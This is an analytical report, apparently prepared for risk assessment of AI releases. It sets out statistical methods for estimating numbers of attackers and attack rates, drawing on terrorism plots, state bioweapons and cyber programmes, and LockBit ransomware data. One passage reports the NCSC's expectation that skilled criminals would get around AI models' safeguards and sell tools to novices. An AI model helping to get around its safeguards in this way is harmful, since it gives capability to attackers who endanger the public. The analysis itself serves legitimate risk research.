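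**Total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1**

This gives (41 × 31 ÷ 13) − 1, or about 97 people. The two lists contain 58 different people, so about 39 are on neither. With only 12 matches, the 90% interval runs from about 70 to 124 even if every assumption holds.

The main assumption is that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. Suppose there are 200 offenders. Independent lists of 40 and 30 would share about six names. But if reporters got some of their 30 names from the police, and the lists shared 12 as a result, the estimate would be 97, about half the true number. Lists that cover different places or types of offender share too few names, which makes the estimate too high. With only three shared names, it would be 317. Offenders who never come to the attention of either police or reporters don't affect the lists, so the method cannot detect them.

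Weaver and Collins (2007), in *Fishing for phishes*, applied the method to phishing, in which criminals use fake messages and websites to steal passwords. They took two reports of phishing sites over 80 days, grouped sites that behaved alike into scams, and compared the reports. The reports captured about 40% of the scams but about 80% of the blocks of internet addresses that hosted them. To estimate the totals, an analyst would therefore multiply the number of observed scams by about 2.5 and the number of observed address blocks by about 1.25. Neither total is an estimate of the number of criminals, since one gang can run many scams.

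This method works poorly on the terrorism databases because they draw on much the same court records and news reports. A plot that the authorities kept quiet would be missing from all of them. The databases would also overlap heavily, so the formula would underestimate how many plots were missing.

### One list with repeat arrests

A single list can be enough if it records how often police caught each person. If many people appear twice, police have probably caught most offenders at least once, and if hardly anyone does, most offenders have probably never been caught. The usual model assumes that arrests follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant rate. If each offender is arrested λ times on average, the chance of no arrests is e^(−λ), and:

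**Total = people caught at least once ÷ (1 − e^(−λ))**

The share of repeat arrests determines λ. *Estimating the Size of a Criminal Population from Police Records* (van der Heijden, Cruyff and van Houwelingen, 2003) used this method to estimate how many people illegally possessed firearms in five Dutch police regions. In 1998 and 1999, police caught 2,561 people once, 72 twice and five three times. If everyone had the same λ, these counts would imply about 44,000 offenders. Letting λ vary with age, sex, region and criminal history raised the estimate to 62,722 (95% interval 43,973 to 81,471), which implies that police had caught about 4% of offenders.

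Only 77 of the 2,638 people were caught more than once, so small errors in the records can change the estimate a lot. If half of the 72 people recorded as arrested twice had been arrested once and entered twice, the simple version of the estimate would have been about 77,000 instead of 44,000. Police had removed duplicate entries from the files as far as possible.

Differences between offenders that the records don't capture push the estimate down. A test found no clear sign of such differences among the firearms offenders, but it did among drunk drivers, so van der Heijden and colleagues treat their figure of 113,771 drunk drivers as a lower bound. *Sensitivity analysis and calibration of population size estimates* (Cruyff and Van der Heijden, 2014) discusses the negative binomial, an alternative model that allows for hidden differences. The data can't determine how large those differences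 are, so the paper suggests trying several values. With one common value, the model would double the simple firearms estimate to about 88,000 and fit the three observed counts about as well.

An arrest can also change a person's chance of being caught again. The estimate is too high if that chance falls because the person goes to prison or becomes more careful, and too low if it rises because police watch the person closely. The researchers read arrest reports and interviewed officers, and concluded that changes in police behaviour had little effect, but they had no such evidence about changes in offenders' behaviour.

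This problem probably makes the method unusable for serious attackers, because a person convicted of plotting a biological attack will rarely be free to try again soon. The method works better for minor, frequent offences, including some cybercrime. Van der Heijden and colleagues advise comparing its estimates with other sources. For ransomware, researchers can use gangs' leaked internal records.

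### Plots as customers in a queue

In *Terror Queues* (2010), Edward Kaplan, an operations researcher at Yale, estimates the number of hidden plots from the work of the agents who look for them. He treats each plot as a customer and each undercover agent as a server. An agent who detects a plot stays busy until the authorities stop it. A customer who leaves unserved represents a successful attack. Unlike in a shop, customers can wait while servers are idle, because the servers have to find them.

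Let X be the number of undetected plots and Y the number of detected ones, which is also the number of busy agents. People start α new plots a year, and an undetected plot becomes an attack at a rate of μ a year. There are f agents, and each free one detects any given plot at a rate of δ a year. A busy agent stops ρ plots a year. When the numbers are steady, the flows must balance:

**New plots = attacks + detections: α = μX + δX(f − Y)**

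**Detections = plots stopped: δX(f − Y) = ρY**

In Kaplan's worked example, people start 100 plots a year and need a year on average to carry one out. There are 30 agents, δ is 0.1, and stopping a detected plot takes three months. The equations give 40 undetected plots and 15 busy agents, who stop 60 plots a year while 40 succeed. Solving the equations again with 60 agents gives 20 undetected plots and 80 stopped a year, so the number of foiled plots rises by a third although people still start 100 a year.

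Kaplan also applies the model to suicide bombings in Israel, which averaged 19 a year from 2000 to 2007. Unpublished figures from the Israel Security Agency suggest that the authorities stopped another 66 a year. The number of undetected plots at any moment is the yearly number of attacks multiplied by the time in years that an attack takes to prepare. Kaplan assumes three months, which gives 4.75 undetected plots. Six months would give 9.5. He presents the case only as an illustration because data on agents are classified and he had to assume their number, though that assumption doesn't affect the estimate of 4.75 plots.

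The model assumes that every plot succeeds unless agents stop it. This may be a fair approximation for suicide bombings, but most people who try to make a biological weapon would probably fail even if nobody stopped them. If no attacks have succeeded, the model gives an estimate of zero undetected plots, however many people are trying.

The equations also assume a steady level of plotting. In one of Kaplan's simulations, the number of new plots jumped from 100 to 150 a year. A year later there were about 64 undetected plots on average, but an agency using the steady-state formula would have estimated 56. An underestimate like this would matter after the release of an AI model that made plotting easier. *Optimal control of a terror queue* (Seidl, Kaplan and colleagues, 2016) extended the model to threats that change over time, but it was meant to work out how many agents to deploy.

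For the United States, Kaplan used a simpler formula that requires no data on agents:

**Plots under way = new plots per year × average duration in years**

Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, found 35 jihadi plots to attack Americans that ended between September 2001 and June 2011, 28 in arrests and seven in attacks or attempted attacks. Nobody can say exactly when a plot begins, so he used court records and news reports to find the earliest and latest plausible start dates for 30 of them. Their estimated average duration was 270 days. At 35 plots in 9.8 years, about 2.6 plots were under way at any time, on average. Kaplan's lecture slides, titled *Terror Queues*, give upper 95% limits of 4.12 for the average number under way and 7 for the actual number at any one time.

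All 35 plots eventually became public, so the estimate leaves out plots that fizzled unnoticed. If just as many fizzled unnoticed and lasted as long, the true number under way was about five. According to the slides, a low number could mean either that the threat is small or that counterterrorism is keeping it small. An analyst who uses the figure as a base rate therefore assumes that policing will continue at the same level.

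### When nothing has happened

For the most feared attacks there may be no cases at all. If attacks occur independently at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). This chance is 5% when rT is about 3, which gives the *rule of three*:

**95% upper bound on the yearly rate = 3 ÷ years without an attack**

Thirty years without an attack therefore give an upper bound of 0.1 a year, or one attack every ten years. The rule is common in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that an operation is safe because none of their first few patients came to harm. It credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

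The bound excludes only high rates:

| True rate | Chance of no attack in 30 years |
|---|---|
| One in 10 years | 5% |
| One in 20 years | 22% |
| One in 200 years | 86% |
| One in 2,000 years | 98.5% |

An analyst who initially thought rates of one attack in 20 years and one in 2,000 years equally likely would, after 30 years without an attack, still give the higher rate an 18% chance. The analyst's average estimate would be about one attack in 100 years, almost entirely because of that 18% chance. After about 60 years without an attack, the odds would favour the lower rate by 20 to 1.

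Dividing the bound by the number of capable people doesn't narrow the range much either. Righetti estimates that 89,000 people could cause an epidemic, so a bound of 0.1 successful attacks a year works out to about 1.1 per million capable people per year. That is above Righetti's highest estimated attempt rate, 0.3 per million, so the absence of successful attacks in the record neither confirms nor contradicts that estimate.

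The rule fails if the rate has changed. Suppose AI models began to give attackers serious help three years ago. The previous 27 years are then evidence about the rate without that help, so the upper bound on the new rate has to come from the last three years alone, and it becomes one attack a year.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations. For example, overestimating the baseline attack rate makes a model release look less important than it is. If the release would add 0.01 attacks a year, it raises an assumed baseline of 0.1 by only 10%, but it multiplies a true baseline of 0.001 by 11.

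Winkler and colleagues recommend a Bayesian estimate instead, which combines the quiet years with whatever else the analyst knows. The result depends heavily on the starting assumption, called a prior. After the same 30 quiet years, three standard priors meant to express ignorance give average rates of one attack in 30 years, one in 60 years and zero. Since no prior is neutral, they prefer one based explicitly on the available evidence, such as the difficulty of the attack and the record of similar ones.

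### Waves and copycats

Attacks often come in waves, as in the campaigns of Aum Shinrikyo and Islamic State. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) reports that deadly terrorist attacks worldwide rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. If the rate had stayed at an average of 180 attacks a year, chance would seldom have moved a year's total more than about 27 above or below that average.

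Under a Poisson model, the variance of the yearly counts (the average squared distance from their mean) equals the mean. The negative binomial model adds a term for clustering:

**Variance = m + m² ÷ k**

Here m is the mean number of attacks a year, and a smaller k means stronger clustering. Take a mean of two attacks a year and a k of 0.5:

| | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 2 | 10 |
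| Chance of a year with no attacks | 14% | 45% |
| Chance of a year with ten or more | 1 in 21,500 | 1 in 27 |

The long-run average is the same, but quiet years and years with many attacks are both much more common, so quiet years are weaker evidence of safety. After 30 years without an attack, the upper bound is 0.17 attacks a year instead of 0.1 if k is 0.1, and 0.32 if k is 0.05. An analyst who has seen no attacks cannot estimate k from the record and has to estimate it from other kinds of attack.

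Even the negative binomial usually treats each year as independent of the last, which is wrong for a campaign that runs for several years. *Self-exciting* models handle this by letting each attack temporarily raise the rate of further attacks. Mohler's (2014) discussion of Clauset and Woodard's article cites such models for terrorist activity and for civilian deaths in Iraq. If each attack inspires half an attack on average, each independent attack leads to an average of two in total, counting itself. An estimate that ignored copycats would then miss half of the harm from a release that caused one more independent attack.

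Attackers copying one another and a shared cause such as a war both produce years with many attacks, so yearly totals can't show which was responsible. One successful attack is a reason to expect more only if attackers copy one another.

Clustering may also depend on the type of attacker. Kaplan argues that a constant-rate model is reasonable for jihadi plots in the United States, because most came from disaffected individuals who acted independently. Organised groups can time their attacks and run campaigns. A clustered model may therefore suit groups and a Poisson model may suit lone attackers, unless a widely reported success or a newly released tool prompts many individuals to try at once.

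### How deadly the worst attacks are

Expected harm also depends on how many people each attack kills, and in terrorism a few attacks account for a large share of the deaths. Clauset and Woodard estimated the probability of at least one attack as deadly as the one on New York on 11 September 2001 occurring between 1968 and 2007. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks, removed the 2001 attack, and fitted curves to the deadliest of the rest. The largest remaining attack had killed about 500 people.

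In the simplest version, the sizes of attacks with at least ten deaths follow a power law:

**Chance that such an attack kills at least x people = (x ÷ 10)^(−1.4)**

For the 2,749 deaths in New York, this gives about 1 in 2,600. There were 994 attacks with at least ten deaths, so the chance that at least one would be that large was about 32%. The full method refitted each curve to 10,000 random resamples of the data:

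| Curve | Estimated chance, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Power law, starting at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point fitted to the data | 35% | 18–67% |

Clauset and Woodard summarise this as 11–35%, the range of the four central estimates. The intervals together run from 6% to 67%. Statistical tests couldn't identify the right type of curve, because the types differ mainly at sizes with almost no data. With the Global Terrorism Database, the power-law estimate was 53%, with an interval of 12–85%. An attack of that size was therefore not extremely unlikely, but its probability remains very uncertain.

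Their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 varied even more, because they also depended on the number of attacks. The chance of at least one attack of that size was 4–12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% with 2,000 and 64–94% with 10,000. All of these estimates assume that the mix of attack sizes stays the same and that attacks don't influence each other's size. According to Paddock's *Editorial* (2013) on the article, discussants questioned whether attacks are independent and all follow the same distribution. Clauset and Woodard consider the assumption reasonable for the whole world over several decades, but not for individual conflicts or very long periods.

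The average size of an attack can be even harder to estimate than the chance of a large one. For international attacks, the fitted power law falls so slowly that its average is infinite. The analyst has to set a maximum death toll, and that choice largely determines the average. The average is about ten deaths per attack if no attack can kill more than 3,000 people, and about 50 if the limit is the world's population.

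New weapons are even harder to account for, because the fitted curves describe past attacks, mostly with guns and explosives, which kill people near the attacker or the device. An infectious disease can keep spreading after the attacker has stopped, so there is no reason to expect its death toll to follow the same curve. Clauset and Woodard analyzed chemical and biological weapons separately and estimated a 2.3% chance (interval 0–8.5%) of at least one attack with them as large as the one in 2001 over the 40 years. That figure is low mainly because attacks with these weapons were rare, and it reflects the weapons attackers had at the time.

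Extending the simple power law to a million deaths gives about one such attack in 400,000 years. Righetti's central estimate for a deliberate epidemic, 0.15% a year, is about 600 times as high, although not every such epidemic would kill a million people. The power-law estimate extrapolates to attacks 2,000 times as large as the largest in the fitted data, while Righetti's depends on judgements about who could cause an epidemic and how often they would try. More data on bombings would make the power-law estimate more precise, but it wouldn't make it a better guide to epidemics.

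## Intelligence estimates of states, groups and suspects

Public databases miss much of what the most capable attackers do, because states hide their weapons programmes and rarely admit to hacking. Intelligence agencies can also use intercepted messages, satellite images and informants, and some governments publish some of their agencies' conclusions. Few of these publications say how many attackers there are. Most name countries or describe groups without giving numbers, and the available figures are for very different things, such as buyers of hacking tools, people under investigation and plots that police stopped.

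### States with biological weapons programmes

The fullest public list is in the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), a yearly report to Congress. This edition covers 2024. In it, the department assesses whether states comply with the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making or keeping biological weapons. The department reports a *violation* only when it has determined that a breach took place, and a *compliance concern* when it suspects a breach but the facts or the law are uncertain.

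| State | Wording of the finding | Current programme? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | "maintains an offensive biological warfare program and is in violation of its obligations" | Yes |
| North Korea | "has an offensive BW program and is in violation of its obligations" | Yes |
| Iran | "has not abandoned its intention to conduct research and development" for offensive purposes | Not determined |
| China | US lacks "sufficient information to determine whether China has fulfilled" its duty to eliminate a past programme | Not determined |

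An analyst counting states with current programmes should therefore start from two rather than four, the number of states that the United States publicly accuses or suspects.

The department defines a programme as an effort, approved by a state's leaders, to acquire, develop, produce or keep biological agents for possible use as weapons. It does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered that the option of producing such weapons be kept open, and that doubt alone could keep Iran out of the first group. The department believes China had a programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and is concerned about some of China's more recent military research.

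The list has changed over the years, sometimes because the department's assessment changed rather than the states' activities. The 2005 edition named six countries as possessing or pursuing biological arms, according to the Arms Control Association: the four on the present list, plus Cuba and Syria. In 2019, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the department said only that it could not conclude that Russia had met its duty to destroy or convert what it inherited from the Soviet Union. The department now holds that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme and never dismantled it. If so, an analyst who counted only confirmed programmes in 2019 would have missed one that had been running all along.

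The public list may also be incomplete. The U.S. Department of State puts some findings in secret annexes. It also judges compliance with a treaty, and a state that never joined the treaty could have a programme without violating it. States' declarations help little. Just over 110 of the treaty's 186 members filed the voluntary yearly declaration for 2024, and China has filed one every year since 1989 without mentioning its past programme.

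Even a complete list would not provide an attack rate, because a programme is an attempt to acquire weapons, and a state can run one for decades without using them. The list also does not show how much a state would gain from an AI model. The department judges that China can probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work with possible weapons uses, but it does not estimate by how much.

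### States with offensive cyber capability

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, along with ransomware groups, as critical threats to American networks, but does not give the number of states able to carry out cyberattacks. In January 2017, US intelligence chiefs told the Senate that more than 30 nations were developing offensive cyber capabilities, according to SC Media's *Intel officials*.

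Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in 2023 that 80 countries had bought commercial intrusion tools or services over the previous ten years, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. By April 2026 the number was about 100, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026).

| Number of states | Date | What the agency counted |
|---|---|---|
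| 4 | March 2026 | States named as critical threats to US networks |
| More than 30 | Late 2016 | States developing offensive capabilities |
| 80 | 2023 | States that had bought commercial tools or services in ten years |
| About 100 | April 2026 | States that have bought commercial intrusion software |

These figures do not show that the number of states able to hack rose from 30 to 100. A state can buy a tool without being able to build one, and some buyers may use it only to spy on their own citizens. A count of everyone who has ever bought a tool also can't fall, even if some buyers stop. The list of four states covers only those that threaten the United States, so it omits the United States and its allies, some of which are among the most capable.

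The purchases show that a state's own skills are a poor guide to its capability tier. The IET reported that the NCSC considered some commercial products as effective as tools that states had developed themselves. A state with few skilled hackers can therefore carry out some operations well above its own level, much as a novice might with a capable AI model. An analyst who sorted states by the size of their cyber agencies would underestimate some of them.

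Incident counts alone don't reveal how many states are attacking or how often each one does. The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed that states were behind about 75% of them, according to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026). That is at least about 150 incidents, which could be an average of 38 each from four states or five each from 30. The count also leaves out undetected intrusions, and the most capable states are probably the best at avoiding detection.

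State and criminal activity also overlap. North Korea probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), the prepared testimony of the US director of national intelligence. An analyst who adds counts of criminal thefts and state operations could therefore count the same theft twice.

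### How the NCSC groups attackers

When the NCSC assesses a threat, it asks what an actor intends to do and what it is capable of doing. The most relevant result for a release decision is the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. It has no formal scale like RAND's OC1 to OC5, but its wording separates four groups:

- **Highly capable states** have the money, training data and expertise to use AI to the full in advanced operations. The NCSC expected that only they would manage this in the near term.
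- **Most other threat groups** would use or adapt commercial and open-source models.
- **Skilled criminals** would find ways around models' safeguards and sell AI-enabled tools as a service.
- **Novice criminals, hackers for hire and hacktivists** would gain from those services, starting "from a low base".

The NCSC does not give the number of attackers in any group or the rate at which they attempt attacks. It does express the probability of its judgements using a British government yardstick, on which "likely" means roughly 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" 95% or more. For example, it judged that the spread of AI-enabled tools was highly likely to give more state and non-state actors the ability to break into systems. The 80–90% is the chance that the number of capable actors rises at all, whether by one group or by 10,000.

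The NCSC also thought that the release of capable open-source models probably made it easier for others to build similar models and specialised tools, for both attack and defence. Skilled criminals can sell such tools to novices, so an analyst who estimated each group's uplift only from its members' own ability to use a model would underestimate the novices' uplift. The grouping may already be out of date, however, because models have improved a great deal since May 2025 and the most capable states' advantage may have narrowed.

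### Plots, suspects and members

Agencies publish more figures about terrorism. In October 2025, MI5, the UK's domestic security service, said that it and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020, and that it was running a near-record number of investigations (MI5, 2025). A year earlier, it had reported 43 disrupted plots since 2017, according to techUK's *MI5 Director General gives latest threat update* (2024).

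The two totals overlap, so the periods can be compared. At most 19 of the 43 plots date from 2020 or later, so at least 24 date from 2017 to 2019, or eight or more a year. Since then the average has been about three a year. If MI5 applied the same definition throughout, the rate of disrupted late-stage plots fell by more than half, yet investigations were close to a record in 2025. Anyone using the number of investigations to track attempts would therefore have got the direction wrong.

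The difference may be partly because MI5 now intervenes earlier. It reported stepping in against "many hundreds of developing threats" over the same period, according to the BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief*. Nobody knows how many of these would have become attacks.

Counts of disrupted plots also leave out the attacks that were carried out. Between July 2021 and November 2022, British authorities stopped eight late-stage plots while three attacks went ahead, according to RUSI's *The Evolving Terror Threat to the UK*. Counting only the disrupted plots would miss more than a quarter of the known attempts.

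Police were monitoring about 1,000 dangerous extremists in Britain, according to HSToday's *Terror Police Reveal They Stopped 19 ‘Late-Stage’ UK Attack Plots*. If each disrupted plot had involved one of these people, about one in 300 would have reached a late stage of plotting each year. But the number of suspects can't be used as the number of attackers, because most suspects never attack anyone, and some may only raise money or spread propaganda. The total also depends on how many people an agency has the staff to watch and how much suspicion it requires before it opens a case. The count also misses some attackers. For instance, MI5 had closed its file on the man who bombed a concert in Manchester in 2017.

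Being a suspect also doesn't imply much skill. techUK reported that 13% of the people MI5 was investigating for terrorism in 2024 were under 18. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, teenagers accounted for a significant share of Islamist plotting in the United States in 2025. It describes one 16-year-old who rammed a police car with a stolen vehicle and tried to stab the officer. An analyst estimating how many people could carry out a biological attack should count very few of these suspects.

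In its US figures for 2025, ODNI counted at least three Islamist attacks and at least 15 disrupted plotters. Several plotters may have worked on one plot, so these figures can't be used to calculate the share of plots that the authorities stopped.

A percentage increase is even harder to use without the starting number. MI5 said it had investigated 35% more people over activity for hostile states than a year earlier (Reuters, 2025). That could mean 35 more people or 350, depending on whether the earlier number was 100 or 1,000. As with foiled plots, the rise may partly reflect more investigation. The suspects are also individuals working for a few governments, so more suspects doesn't mean more hostile states.

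Estimates of group membership are larger still. The U.S. Intelligence Community believes that al-Qaeda probably has 15,000 to 28,000 members and Islamic State 12,000 to 18,000. Both have grown mainly through local wars in Africa. Only three of their branches stand out as the most likely to support plots abroad: al-Qaeda's in Yemen and Islamic State's in South Asia and Syria. For attacks that require an organised team, the number of these branches is a better starting point than total membership.

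### The Soviet Union and Iraq

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 but kept a large secret biological weapons programme. In a January 1984 report to Congress, the US government accused it of breaking the treaty, so Western agencies believed by then that a programme existed, but they did not know how big it was.

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute that worked for the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain. By most accounts, his information implied that the programme was about ten times as large as Western agencies had suspected. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the programme's nominally civilian arm, moved to the United States in 1992 and supported Pasechnik's account. He later estimated that the programme had about 60,000 staff at its peak. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed in April 1992 that the programme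 had existed.

Analysts had missed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program partly because much of the work took place in institutes that appeared to do ordinary medical and industrial research. Satellite images could show buildings but not their purpose, and the West had no well-placed source before Pasechnik. The United States had also given up its own biological weapons in 1969, which made it easier to assume that the Soviet Union saw little military value in them.

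Iraq had also hidden a real biological weapons programme, which UN inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. They did so in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint assessment, which put the chemical stockpile at at least 100 tons and possibly as much as 500.

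After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched for the weapons, found no such stockpiles, only chemical munitions from before the 1991 war. It concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and it found no direct evidence of plans for a new biological programme after 1996. The chemical stockpile was therefore far smaller than the low end of the published range.

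A presidential commission reported in 2005 on why the estimates of Iraq's weapons had been wrong. Agencies had little new information because inspectors had left Iraq in 1998. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came almost entirely from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence controlled access to him, and he later admitted that he had lied. Analysts also assumed that Iraq was still hiding weapons, as it had before, and took the lack of evidence as a sign that it was hiding them well.

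About 100 intelligence reports came from one source, Curveball, and such repetition could create false confidence. If an analyst starts with even odds that a programme exists, and each report is four times as likely if it does as if it doesn't, one report would raise the probability to 80%, or less if the source might be lying. Three independent reports would raise it to over 98%, but three from the same person would raise it little more than one would.

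The two errors would affect a count of attackers differently. An analyst listing states with biological programmes in 1985 would have correctly included the Soviet Union but underestimated its capability. An analyst making the same list in 2002 would have wrongly included Iraq. In both cases the agencies had little direct evidence, so they assumed that the Soviet Union thought as the United States did and that Iraq was behaving as it had before. These are well-known failures, so they illustrate how such estimates go wrong but not how often.

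### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Agencies keep their evidence secret to protect their sources, which prevents readers from finding errors like the reliance on Curveball. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 report for offering little evidence while the US government was leaving arms control agreements. A finding based on secret evidence can still be correct, but repetition by other governments or the press adds little support unless they have evidence of their own.

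Incentives can also distort what governments publish. Officials are likely to face an inquiry if they fail to warn of an attack, but they usually face few consequences for warning of one that never comes. Warnings can help justify budgets too. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the head of the NCSC said his agency was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, and that the government announced £90 million for cyber defence at the same time. Governments also have reasons to say less, since a public accusation can expose a source or damage relations with another state.

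Bias can develop without direct political pressure. The commission on Iraq found no evidence that politicians had made analysts change their conclusions, but it found that analysts worked in a setting that discouraged doubts about the accepted view.

Confidence levels are a poor substitute for the evidence. In US intelligence, "high confidence" describes the quality of the information behind a judgement and has no fixed numerical meaning, so an analyst can't convert it into a 90% interval. Outsiders can't work out how often high-confidence judgements are right, because they would need a full set with the outcomes and agencies publish only a selection. The 2002 estimate separated capability from intent, with high confidence that Iraq had the weapons but low confidence about when Iraq would use them or whether it would share them with al-Qaeda. Even if the weapons had existed, the estimate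 would have been a weak basis for predicting how often Iraq would attempt attacks.

An analyst can still use official findings by treating each as a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose the analyst gives Russia and North Korea a 95% chance each of having a biological programme, Iran 40% and China 15%, and expects 0.5 programmes across all other states combined. The expected total is then about three. These inputs are all invented. The figure for other states is the hardest to improve, because the public findings contain almost no evidence about programmes that nobody suspects.

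## Counts from ransomware and other criminal markets

Governments keep most of their evidence about hostile states secret, but ransomware gangs publicise many of their own attacks. Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the gang can demand payment for the key. Most gangs also steal data and threaten to publish it on a *leak site*, where they name organisations that refuse to pay. This gives researchers thousands of cases a year. They also have two sets of internal records from LockBit, once the most prolific gang, which they can use to check what outsiders had inferred about it.

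Researchers use six main kinds of evidence to count cybercriminals, and each has its own unit:

| Evidence | What it counts | Why the total can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leak-site posts | Organisations a gang says it attacked | Some victims never appear, and gangs repost old ones |
| Forum accounts | User names | One person can have several, and a team can share one |
| Cryptocurrency payments | Ransoms sent to known addresses | Many addresses are unknown, and some currencies are hard to trace |
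| Named threat clusters | Intrusions that analysts attribute to the same people | One group can have several names |
| Victim surveys | Organisations or people reporting an attack | Few respondents are victims, and nobody checks their answers |
| Police seizures and leaks | Accounts inside one organisation | Other organisations may be very different |

None of these figures is a direct count of people, and the number of accounts is an especially poor substitute. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026) describes seven people who rented out phone numbers from 40,000 SIM cards. Their customers used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts.

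### LockBit's own records

LockBit's core developers leased their software to *affiliates*, who chose the victims, broke into their networks and kept about 80% of each ransom. When an international police operation took over the gang's servers in February 2024, Krebs on Security reported that LockBit had claimed more than 2,000 victims and extorted over $120 million. LockBit's leak site listed victims but did not show how many affiliates had attacked them.

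Police first found 187 affiliates who had registered since January 2022, according to TechRadar's *LockBit registered nearly 200 "affiliates" over the past two years*. The UK National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, published that May, raised the number to 194 and gave figures for later stages. A year later, someone hacked the gang's new affiliate panel, the website where affiliates prepared attacks and negotiated, and published about four months of its data. Gray, Manatova and colleagues, in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, traced the same stages there:

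| Affiliates who | Seized records, to February 2024 | Leaked panel, December 2024 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 194 | 75 |
| Built an attack | 148 (76%) | 54 (72%) |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 (61%) | 35 (47%) |
| Apparently received a ransom | 80 (41%) | 10 (13%) |

An analyst could defend counting LockBit attackers as the affiliates who registered, those who built an attack, or those who negotiated with a victim. Registering shows an interest in attacking. Building an attack means generating a copy of the ransomware for a target, which is a reasonable definition of an attempt. However, only a negotiation proves that the affiliate used that copy.

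Even the number who registered is uncertain. The security company Searchlight Cyber says two of the 75 accounts probably belonged to LockBit's administrator. Trellix's *Inside the LockBit's Admin Panel Leak* found 46 more possible user names in the panel's logs, which would raise the total to 121. Gray and colleagues found 3,693 invitation records, which they believe the panel created whenever somebody clicked a recruitment link. A researcher using only Bitcoin transactions would have found 12 registration fees.

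The attempt rate depends on the same choice. In the 20 months or so from June 2022 to February 2024, affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks, and at least 2,110 victims entered some form of negotiation. That gives the following approximate rates:

| Who counts as an actor | Actors | Attacks built per actor per year | Negotiating victims per actor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit as one organisation | 1 | 4,200 | 1,270 |
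| Affiliates who registered | 194 | 22 | 6.5 |
| Affiliates who built an attack | 148 | 28 | 8.6 |
| Affiliates who negotiated | 119 | Not known | 10.6 |

All four rows describe the same activity. The rates are averages over the whole period, so affiliates who joined late or left early must have worked faster than these rates while they were active. The number of attacks built also overstates the number of targets, because affiliates often build several versions for one victim. Affiliates in the leaked panel built 1,183 attacks, but Gray and colleagues could confirm only 118 victims.

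Affiliates differed greatly in how active they were. Over the whole 20 months, those who built any attacks averaged about 47 each, and those who negotiated averaged 18 victims each. After an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit said it had expelled the affiliate responsible, but the National Crime Agency found that this person had stayed, built another 127 attacks and negotiated with 50 victims.

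Specialists can also confuse affiliates with attacks. Gray and colleagues conclude that the share of LockBit's victims who paid fell from 54% to 11.5% after the police operation. They calculated the 54% by dividing 80 by 148, treating the 148 as attacks. But 148 is the National Crime Agency's count of affiliates who built attacks, so 54% is the share of those affiliates who ever received a ransom. The 11.5% is 18 payments divided by 156 builds that reached a victim.

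In the leaked panel, the figure comparable to the earlier one is 10 of 54 affiliates, or 19%, so the fall was about threefold rather than nearly fivefold. Some of the fall may also be because the later affiliates had less time to collect a ransom. They had four months, while some of the earlier ones had two years.

### Victims who never reach a leak site

The leaked panel also let researchers check how much of LockBit's activity outsiders could see. Trellix identified 103 organisations that had negotiated with LockBit affiliates. Only 12 of the 103 appeared on LockBit's leak site, and one appeared on the site of another gang, RansomHub.

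Trellix confirmed only 18 payments, so at most 18 of the 90 names are missing because the victim paid before the gang listed them, which is the usual explanation. Some negotiations were probably still going on when the data ended, and in other cases the affiliate may have had no stolen data worth publishing. New operations can also stay off the leak sites for a while. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* identified more than 15 victims of a new LockBit version before the gang had publicly listed any.

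Counts from leak sites can also be too high. Of the 39 organisations that LockBit's site named while the panel was in use, Gray and colleagues could match only 29 to attacks built in that panel. The attacks on the other ten may have been built in LockBit's main panel, which the hacker did not publish, or the ten may not have been new victims. After the 2024 seizure, the National Crime Agency caught LockBit reposting old victims and claiming attacks that used other gangs' software.

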